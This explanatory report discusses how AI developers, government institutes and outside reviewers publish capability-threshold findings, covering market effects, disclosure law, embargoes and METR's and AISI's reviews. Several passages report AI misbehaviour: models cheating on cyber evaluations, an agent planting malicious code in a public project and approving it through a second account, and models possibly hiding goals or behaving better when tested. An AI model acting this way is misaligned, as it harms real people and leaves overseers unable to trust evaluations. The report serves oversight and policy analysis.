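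A small change in wording can move markets. On 28 January 2004, the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged but replaced its earlier pledge to keep rates low for a "considerable period" with a statement that it could "be patient" (Federal Reserve, 2004). Petruno (2004) reported in *Stocks Tumble as Fed Signals Shift on Rates* that the Dow Jones share index fell 1.3% that day and bond yields jumped. A change from "cannot rule out" to "may meet" in a threshold determination is about as small, which is another reason to reuse standard wording until the finding changes.

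Remarks outside the official statement can move markets more than the statement itself. Swanson and Jayawickrema (2025), in *Speeches by the Fed Chair Are More Important Than FOMC Announcements*, studied 927 speeches and appearances before Congress by Fed chairs between 1988 and 2023. These moved share prices and all but the shortest-term interest rates more than the committee's announcements did, because chairs usually revealed the direction of policy beforehand. An AI company's chief executive could similarly reveal a threshold determination in an interview before the company publishes its official notice.

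Economists disagree about what investors learn from an announcement. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2013) measured interest rates in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Fed announcement, because prices at the start of that window already reflected earlier public news. When the Fed surprised investors with tighter policy, professional forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth. Like Campbell and colleagues, Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that the forecasters saw the announcement as a sign of a stronger economy. They attributed about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates to this "information effect".

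Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, replied that the Fed and the forecasters were probably both responding to the same public news, such as a jobs report. The eight announcements that contributed most to the earlier result came in months when the economy was clearly strengthening or weakening. When they controlled for recent economic news, a surprise tightening was associated with lower growth forecasts, as theory predicts. They also surveyed the forecasters, who generally said that they revised their forecasts in the conventional direction after Fed announcements or not at all. The Fed's internal forecasts were about as accurate as private-sector ones, so it had little inside knowledge to reveal.

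An AI company has private knowledge about its unreleased models, so a threshold determination should have a larger information effect than an interest rate decision. But Bauer and Swanson's objection still applies when a notice follows other news. If a government institute reports on Tuesday that a model broke into a simulated network, and the company announces on Thursday that the model has crossed a threshold, Thursday's price changes may be partly a late response to Tuesday's report.

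### Share prices after AI announcements

At 1 p.m. Eastern time on 20 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests fixes. Investors began selling cybersecurity shares within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CrowdStrike closed almost 8% lower and Cloudflare just over 8% lower. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of shares across the sector, lost 4.9%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026). CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reported that JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they build, fell nearly 25%. CrowdStrike fell about another 11% the following Monday.

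Some of the fall in share prices may have come from a misunderstanding. Madeline Brooks, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out that the new tool checks code before a company deploys it, while the large security platforms watch systems that are already running. That difference would explain a large fall in JFrog's shares better than one in CrowdStrike's.

In the second case, Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post about a more capable model, Mythos, in an unsecured data store, and Fortune reported its contents. On Friday 27 March the same fund fell 4.5%, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5%, according to VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report*. The wider US market also fell that day because of geopolitical tensions and weak consumer sentiment. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) quoted the investment firm Stephens,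 which thought models like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security products. The bank Berenberg said in a note that the model's reported security functions were not new in principle (ShareCompare, 2026).

Anthropic launched a product in February, and one of its drafts leaked in March. Neither event was a threshold determination. Investors seem to have worried at least partly about new competition for security companies, which is a different concern from whether a model is dangerous.

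CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that Zscaler fell 11.4% in a day and CrowdStrike 7.5% after Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview in April, even though many leading security companies were working with Anthropic on the project. The losses did not last. By 21 May, the Global X fund had gained 26% that month, its best on record, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). Investors had apparently come to expect that customers would spend more on defence in response to more capable attackers.

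The Astra notices were threshold determinations, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the market reaction to them. OpenAI gave Axios the first one as an exclusive on Friday 7 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) followed at 8:58 p.m. Eastern time, almost five hours after US markets closed. On Monday, the first full trading day afterwards, CrowdStrike rose 5.28% and Palo Alto Networks 4.90%, both to record highs. The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* linked the gains to the Black Hat conference and to analysts' raised price targets, and did not mention Astra. The notice may have contributed, but daily prices are not enough to separate its effect from that of a week of other news about AI attacks.

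The September finding is no easier to study. OpenAI briefed reporters on Tuesday 1 September, and Forlini's (2026) story, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, is timestamped 4 p.m. Eastern, when US share trading closes. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra and committed $1 billion to cyberdefence (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*). Any price change after that could reflect the release, the funding commitment or both.

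OpenAI was privately held, so its shares had no daily price and analysts had to rely on indirect measures. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, futures tied to OpenAI's expected value as a listed company fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic's fell 1.8%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in AI developers, but their other businesses are so large that it is hard to infer much about one model from their share prices.

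### Testing whether a notice moved a price

An event study estimates how much of a price change the wider market cannot explain. Suppose cybersecurity shares fall 5.0% on the day of a notice, while the market as a whole falls 1.0%. Over the previous few months, the sector typically moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. This figure is its sensitivity. The market's fall therefore accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the sector's:

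unexplained change = −5.0% − (1.2 × −1.0%) = −3.8%

The next step is to compare this with ordinary days. If the sector's unexplained daily change has a standard deviation of 1.5%, the fall is about 2.5 times the normal daily swing.

That does not prove the notice caused the fall. Even if daily swings followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce one at least this large, up or down, nearly three times a year, and real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. The sensitivity is also an estimate. If it were really 1.8, the unexplained fall would be 3.2%, or 2.1 times normal. The calculation removes only the market's general movement, so if a large security company issued a poor profit forecast on the same day, the effect of that forecast would still look like an effect of the notice.

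People also tend to study the days when prices moved, which guarantees that they will find a movement. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) takes the sounder approach of pooling 29 releases of leading AI models. Shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by 1.7 percentage points from the release day through the next five trading days, but by only 0.9 points after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Even this list has the same problem, because it includes the day US investors noticed DeepSeek R1, a week after its release.

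A body will need several notices before it can learn much about their effect on the market. If notices lowered the sector's share prices by an average of 1%, the effect of a single notice would be too small to distinguish from the normal 1.5% swing. Averaging nine unrelated notices would cut the noise to 0.5%, enough to detect the effect about half the time. The four Astra notices would not count as four separate events, because they concerned the same model and readers of the later ones already knew about the earlier ones.

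For measuring market reactions, precise timing helps more than waiting for extra cases. Nakamura and Steinsson found that the background noise in one-day windows can make estimates look far more certain than they are. The selling that began within minutes of the Claude Code Security launch is therefore better evidence of the launch's effect than the day's total fall. A body should print the exact release time on every notice so others can do this analysis.

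Analysts should look at prices and trading volume separately. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined an Anthropic event on 24 February 2026, when trading in older business-service companies rose to about twice its normal level. Trading in a comparison group of software and infrastructure companies rose almost as much, but only some of the companies' share prices fell sharply. Heavy trading shows that investors are paying attention or disagree with one another, not that they think the news is bad.

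### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic listed in the United States in November 2026, which brought it under Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure). The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted this rule in 2000 to stop companies from favouring some investors over others. If a listed company deliberately gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the information within 24 hours or before the next day's trading starts, whichever is later.

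The rule covers "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an event that may not happen, US courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A precautionary verdict could be material even if the company put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at only 5%, because the safeguards might delay an important model for months.

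Regulation FD does not generally restrict what a company tells journalists or government agencies, and it exempts people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can therefore still warn an institute or a power company in advance. It could probably also give a reporter an exclusive, but it would then depend on one newsroom to reach every investor at the same time.

Insider trading law already covered shares in private companies, but the law is much easier to break after a listing because employees can sell their shares in seconds. Staff who know about a material finding must not trade on it or pass it to someone who might. This affects more people than the panel, because each of the 200 or more employees who can read Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports may now hold information that could move the share price.

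The ban should also cover other companies' shares. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for insider trading. He had bought options in a similar business after learning that a larger company was about to buy his employer. Lawyers disagree about how far the case extends, but an AI company should assume that it could apply to an employee who bets against cybersecurity shares before a notice. The company's own rules can go further than the law and ban bets on prediction markets and on futures linked to unlisted rivals.

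Under US law, a listed company can often wait to publish a material fact unless a specific duty requires it to disclose sooner. But if it does speak, it must not leave out facts that would change the meaning of what it said. A company that described a model as "in routine testing" after its panel had found a possible threshold crossing would take a serious legal risk.

### Whom to tell first

Everyone outside the company should learn of most determinations at the same time. An urgent danger justifies giving earlier notice to people who can reduce it, under an embargo (an agreement not to publish or share the information before a set time).

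| Stage | Who hears | What they receive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the body decides | Executives, the board and the staff who must act | The verdict and the reasons | The company lists their names and bans them from trading |
| Next, within hours if possible | The makers of affected software or equipment, and the government agencies responsible for defence against the threat | The technical detail they need to fix or assess the problem | Written agreement on confidentiality and trading |
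| Once there is something useful to do | Operators of critical services, such as hospitals and power grids | What to protect and which updates to expect, but no method of attack | The same |
| Publication | Users, investors, journalists, rival developers and all other staff | The full public notice | One stated time for everybody |

The trading condition matters because many defenders are listed companies whose share prices may move on the news. If the notice is material and will appear during trading hours, the main US exchanges also expect a listed company to alert them at least ten minutes beforehand so they can pause trading if necessary.

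Journalists can receive an embargoed copy shortly before publication, but it should go to several outlets, including some that specialise in security, because an exclusive gives one outlet's interpretation a head start. In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans, so the company apparently spoke to the government as well as to a reporter. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had also warned any defenders.

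When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws, it said it was "in the process of disclosing" them to the software's maintainers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI gave no technical details, so the harm was probably small. But attackers learned that the flaws existed before OpenAI had finished telling the maintainers about them. OpenAI could have waited to mention the flaws until the fixes were ready without weakening its verdict.

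An embargo can also end early. Researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about two serious flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in mid-2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to public software, and the news emerged six days early. Intel had not yet told the US government's computer emergency team. A body should therefore finish the public notice before it sends the first private warning, and agree in advance to publish it at once if the news gets out.

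### Fixed dates or immediate notices

Fixed publication dates make silence easier to interpret and give a company less freedom to release bad news when few people will notice. A decision body could publish a short notice every quarter listing the models it has assessed, even if none has crossed a threshold. But holding urgent findings until the next date would waste time that defenders need.

Holding a finding also gives it more time to leak. Suppose 50 people know the finding and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it on any given day. The chance of a leak is about 10% over two days and 78% over 30. If it leaked, investors with good contacts would hear it before hospitals did.

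The Fed announces rate decisions on a schedule but sometimes acts sooner. In January 2008 it cut its rate by three-quarters of a percentage point nine days before a scheduled meeting. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, argued that "seven trading days is a long time in financial markets". A safety panel can use a similar rule and publish immediately if anyone outside the company could usefully act before the next scheduled date. An unscheduled notice will alarm some readers, so it should explain why the panel did not wait.

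The best time to release less urgent notices is probably after US markets close, Monday to Thursday. Investors then have the evening to read the reasons, although some trading continues after hours. A Friday evening release gives them longer, but it reaches security teams when many of their staff have gone home. If defenders need to act within hours, the body should publish as soon as the notice is ready, even during trading hours.

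### Softening a finding to calm investors

Executives who expect a fall in the share price may ask for gentler wording. Nakamura and Steinsson offer a limited argument for withholding bad news. They suggest publishing it usually helps when the Fed can respond by cutting its interest rate, but withholding it may be best when the rate is already near zero. An AI company can nearly always respond to a threshold crossing by adding safeguards, and defenders can prepare. If a flaw has no fix yet, the company can withhold the flaw's details and still publish the verdict.

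Softening the verdict would also require a good forecast of how investors will react. Anyone who toned down a cyber finding in April 2026 to protect security companies would have been trying to prevent a fall that reversed within weeks. The same warning about AI can also affect industries differently. Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Rallied While AI Stocks Sank* reports that on 14 September, cybersecurity shares rose while chipmakers' shares fell, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development.

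Gentle wording shifts the loss to people who buy shares before the truth comes out, and they may sue. Once readers suspect that a body writes "may have crossed" when it means "has crossed", they will also treat every precautionary verdict as a confirmed crossing, and the body will be unable to express real doubt without alarming them.

A body can reduce needless alarm by adding facts that make wrong inferences less likely. For example, it could write, "This finding concerns an unreleased model. It does not affect the models our customers use today. We will delay the new model by at least 60 days." Investor relations staff can check those sentences for accuracy, but they should not see the draft until the panel has settled the verdict.

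## Publishing the findings of government institutes and outside reviewers

A company controls the wording of its own notice, but government institutes, non-profits and security firms may also publish findings about the same model. Most can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and none can rule that it has crossed the developer's threshold. Their work is still useful to readers because these organisations have less to gain from a launch than the company does.

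### What the institutes publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is unusually open. It has reported on named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and in July 2026 it disclosed that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also admitted a failure of its own, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI published an incident report and later an analysis of why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had behaved this way.

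The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026 that it had run 40 evaluations, but only a few of the results are public. The EU's AI Office receives much more information than it releases. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Models are usually listed because of the computing power used to train them, so being listed does not show that a model has crossed a developer's threshold.

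| Body | What it publishes | What it keeps private | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Findings on named models, trends, test methods and an account of its own incident | Confidential material from developers, and details that would help attackers | None |
| US CAISI | Selected assessments, such as a joint one with AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Most results of its tests before release | None of its own, though the White House can act on its tests |
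| EU AI Office | The list of models with systemic risk, and guidance for companies | Companies' full safety frameworks and model reports | The Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model |

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked a finding could give the institute less time with its next model. Nothing suggests that this risk has softened AISI's reports. AISI doesn't face the same risk with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. It needed no developer's permission to report that two recent Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

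An institute can also publish general trends when it cannot discuss a particular model. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems and reports how their abilities are changing. Governments can use these trends to plan, but a reader cannot use an average across all the systems to judge whether a company was right about one of them.

### The UK findings on Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

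GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's results are strong evidence of how well it can attack this network, but they show little about how it would do against others.

The test also had several limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) put in its opening paragraph.

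| Test condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Makes an attack look easier than it would be for an ordinary customer |
| No security team was watching the network | Makes an attack look easier than it would be against an alert organisation |
| A setup error gave the models a head start | Makes the network look easier to break into than AISI intended |
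| AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its release | Could make the result too high or too low |

The three limits with a clear direction make the models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. Other limits make models look less dangerous. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker with more money might therefore have got further. An institute should say whether each limit makes the model look more or less dangerous, because readers who see only a list of caveats may discount the whole finding. If a setup error made a test easier, the institute should also report how many successful attempts relied on it.

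AISI's wording in April is a good example for others. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once the model had access to them. Readers can tell from "at least" that the model may be able to do more, and they can tell from the description of the targets what AISI tested.

In December, AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. "Support" was the right word because AISI reported what the models did and left OpenAI to decide whether a simulated network with nobody defending it counts as a hardened target. An institute could use "does not settle" and "weighs against" in the same way.

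The finding also filled a gap in OpenAI's September evidence, which was mostly about individual flaws. AISI tested whole attacks, which are more relevant to the other way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39% of its Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its Elite ones. This result and AISI's can both be correct, though they may appear to conflict, because Irregular used real software and hardware while AISI used a simulated network. Only OpenAI can say which kind of target its definition means, and it should do so in its next notice.

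AISI's report came 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was late for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's rating. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch that month, but published nothing on it until about two weeks after the launch. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, so readers could at least expect a result. An institute that has finished its tests could publish a one-page statement on the day of the launch, with a date for the full report.

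Informal remarks can also overshadow a careful report. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests, and the phrase appeared in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model's fastest attempt took five hours, but its median was 15.4 hours. Constantin gave both figures, but many people read only headlines. An institute should put the median in the first sentence of its report, and its leaders should use the same figure in their own posts.

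### The US handling of GPT-5.6

The US government had far more influence over the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 but explained far less. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns, and the administration asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 customers initially.

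Nobody published the criteria for approval. OpenAI executives told reporters they could not share details of how the White House chose. The company sent a list of customers and received feedback, as WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. President Trump had also signed an executive order promising a voluntary process for early government access, lasting up to 30 days before a wider release, but OpenAI's executives said this process did not exist yet. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the company had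 made clear the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

The government lifted the restrictions in early July, after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. The public learned this from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the date of the full release as 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but kept the text private, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

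A hospital's security team could conclude from such a clearance that CAISI had found less danger than officials feared, that OpenAI had added safeguards, or that the agencies had just needed two weeks to prepare their own defences. In the last case, the hospital would still be exposed. The approved customers also gained early access to a powerful tool, and their competitors could not find out how to qualify.

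Officials had good reason to keep some things secret, such as intelligence about particular attackers, but that does not justify hiding the general test for approving a customer. The US had used its influence without publishing a standard, while the UK, which had no power over the release, had published detailed results. The missing standard is the larger problem for a company that wants to plan a launch or a citizen who wants to know whether officials acted fairly.

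Congress may eventually turn this informal influence into law. Transformer reported in December on three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed. Any such law should require the regulator to publish its standard before applying it, announce each decision to block, limit or clear a model, and give its main reasons. If the regulator allows some customers early access, it should also publish the conditions.

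### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Companies also invite private organisations to check their work. Anthropic's policy sets terms for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic calls these reviews an experiment because no established procedure exists.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Neither the reviewing organisation, the reviewers nor anyone above them may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there |
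| Selection | Anthropic consults its Board and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Access | Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers |
| Timing | Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days |
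| Redactions | Reviewers comment on the amount removed, Anthropic's reasons, the balance with the public interest, and whether anything removed bears on their disagreements |
| Freedom to publish | Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them |

These are good terms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the Board, and the reviewers' comments may appear 37 days after that. By then, the comments can influence only later decisions. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

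Dividing a report among specialist reviewers makes sense for technical detail, but each may find their own part sound while nobody checks how the parts fit together. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, some of the worst problems it found were in the links between steps. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole report.

The rule on financial interests also needs updating now that Anthropic has listed its shares. A reviewer's manager could own some through a pension fund without knowing it. Anthropic should state whether such indirect holdings count as a financial interest, or it may have to exclude well-qualified reviewers for trivial holdings.

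### METR's two reviews of one report

METR tried a similar process in February and March 2026 on the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic assessed whether the model might take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version.

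METR published both reviews. The later one, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists the issues METR dropped after the revision, including two significant ones and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. If METR had published only the later review, readers would have seen a better report and milder criticism without knowing that the earlier criticism had improved the report. METR (2026) advised readers to use the earlier review because it covered the report as METR first received it.

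METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It rated its agreement with each claim separately from the quality of the reasoning, so it could accept this conclusion while recording significant problems in the argument for it. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

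The reviewers learned things in private that readers could not have learned from Anthropic's report. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments, on whether the model could complete a suspicious task unnoticed, was flawed and probably overstated the model's ability. That was reassuring about the model, but METR wrote that it now thought other experiments were somewhat more likely to contain undetected errors.

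METR judged that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding. It suggested a more accurate label for one redaction and thought Anthropic could safely release part of another. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the extra information it had shared privately, so METR's approval covered only the marked redactions.

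### Who may delay, edit or veto a review

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and METR was free to tell readers if Anthropic did so. The only change was that METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it aimed to limit companies to redactions in the future.

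A veto over publication can mislead readers even if companies rarely use it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, seven favourable and three critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers would see seven favourable reviews out of eight and think 88% of reviewers were satisfied, when the true figure was 70%.

Letting reviewers announce when they start work would reduce this problem, because readers could then ask what happened to the two missing reviews. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. Having no veto would be better still, and Anthropic's current policy appears to provide for this in the formal reviews it covers.

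Government institutes need similar rules. AISI is part of the UK's science ministry, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A ministry may want good relations with a company that plans to invest, so the access agreement should settle the following points before testing begins. The institute should publish that part of the agreement.

| Request | Who may make it | Limit |
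|---|---|---|
| Correct a factual error | The developer | The tester decides whether to accept the correction |
| Remove dangerous or confidential detail | The developer or a security agency | The tester marks the gap and states whether it affects the conclusion |
| Delay publication | The developer, a security agency, or the maker of software with an unfixed flaw | The request gives a reason and an end date, and the tester may publish its general conclusion in the meantime |
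| Change the conclusion or stop publication | Nobody | None needed |

A developer may reasonably worry that a tester will publish something false and damaging. It can write a reply for the tester to publish alongside the findings, so it does not need a veto.

Testers also have to be free to publish inconclusive results. METR did this with its evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol could act on its own, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. If testers published only clear results, readers would overestimate how much testing can establish.

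### When several voices help

The evidence is mixed on whether a central bank communicates less effectively when its members give their own views in public. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that a central bank speaking with a cacophony of voices may in effect have no voice. But *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2007) found that investors predicted the decisions of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank about equally well, even though the Federal Reserve's members often gave their own views in public and the European Central Bank's mostly kept to a common line.

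In *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, Lustenberger and Rossi (2020) found that when central bankers gave more speeches, private forecasts tended to be less accurate and to differ more from one another. The speeches may not have been the cause, since central bankers probably have more to talk about when the economy is hard to predict.

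Investors may have coped with the Fed's many speakers because they knew whose view usually prevailed. In the years Ehrmann and Fratzscher studied, it was Alan Greenspan's. Readers of AI announcements may not know that AISI cannot decide whether a model is Critical, or that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so every statement should name the body that makes the determination.

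A second assessment is more useful if it brings separate evidence. Suppose that a developer and an institute each reach the right answer 80% of the time, and that a reader starts with even odds. If their tests are independent and they agree, the reader should be 94% confident in their answer. If the institute merely repeated the developer's tests and always made the same mistakes, the reader should be only 80% confident, the same as with one assessment. If their errors were identical half the time and independent otherwise, the figure would be 86%. An institute should therefore disclose which tests, tools and data it shares with the developer.

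The UK's announcements on 1 December show how government bodies can divide the work. AISI described what the models had done and under what conditions. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC addressed the people who run computer networks and told organisations to reassess their defences. Neither body tried to make OpenAI's determination, and a network manager could act on the NCSC's advice without interpreting the test.

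### A rule for publishing disagreement

When a developer and an institute disagree, they should publish their findings at the same time, link to each other's, and try to agree on one paragraph explaining why they differ. The cause is likely to be one of the following, and each calls for a different explanation.

| Cause of the disagreement | What the two bodies should publish |
|---|---|
| They tested different versions or used different settings | The version, tools, budget and safeguards in each test, and a date for repeating one test under the other's conditions |
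| They used different tests | What each test measures and what it cannot show |
| They interpret the same results differently | Each body's probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and the main reason for it |
| They interpret the threshold differently | The disputed words, and what each body takes them to mean |

The institute should send its findings to the developer ten working days before publication. If they cannot agree on the joint paragraph by the planned publication date, each should publish its own explanation that day. Otherwise the developer could delay an unwelcome finding by continuing to argue. An urgent danger to the public would justify shorter notice.

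When a developer and a government institute disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, they need a rule for which safeguards apply until they resolve the dispute. If either puts the probability of a crossing above the developer's published cutoff, the developer should treat the model as having crossed. The institute may be too cautious, because it doesn't bear the burden of needless safeguards. A time limit on the rule would limit that burden, and the two could use the time to run the disputed test together.

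A developer's notice under this rule might read: "We think there is a 3% chance that this model has crossed the threshold. The AI Security Institute, which tested it at our invitation but does not make this determination, puts the chance at 15%. We both saw the model break into a simulated network. The institute thinks the model would also succeed against an active security team, and we think it would not. Because the institute's estimate is above our 5% cutoff, we will apply the stronger safeguards for 60 days while we and the institute repeat the test with defenders present. We are publishing the institute's findings, which we could not edit, alongside this notice."

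## Correcting the record and answering for past decisions

When a developer and an institute repeat a disputed test, they may find that one of them was wrong. A safeguard can also fail after the notice is published, or the company can rewrite the threshold. Readers should know which of these happened, because a verdict that changes with new evidence is no reason to distrust the body, but a threshold that changes just before a launch may be.

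### Four kinds of change

| What changed | What the update should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about the same model | The old and new verdicts with their dates, the evidence, and when the body received it | OpenAI moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days |
| An error in the original notice | The old text beside the new, who found the error and when, and whether it affects the verdict | Anthropic counted a missing survey reply as a "no" |
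| A failed safeguard | When it failed, when the company restored it, whom it left unguarded, what records survive, and the revised risk for that period | Anthropic's biological filters did not run on some traffic for 11 months |
| A rewritten threshold | Both texts side by side, the reason, who approved it, and each affected model's verdict under both | Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 |

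A body should report its lapses separately from changes to its rules, even when the two are connected. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted several lapses under its first safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy required. The same update introduced a new policy that extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had sensible reasons for the changes, including that rushed tests tend to be worse. But readers learned about the lapses and the looser rules together, and could fairly wonder whether Anthropic had changed the rules because it had broken them.

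A body that corrects one determination also has to revisit every determination that depends on it. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming or human trials, because it judged the model no more dangerous than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already found to be below the threshold. If Anthropic reversed its determination on Mythos Preview, it would no longer have that reason for testing Opus 4.8 lightly. A notice should therefore list the earlier determinations it relies on.

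### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to 15 July. The report changed two risk ratings, for different reasons.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with wide access to important systems deliberately does something that leads to catastrophe. The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main one occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real internet targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, it tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used a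 second account to approve its own change.

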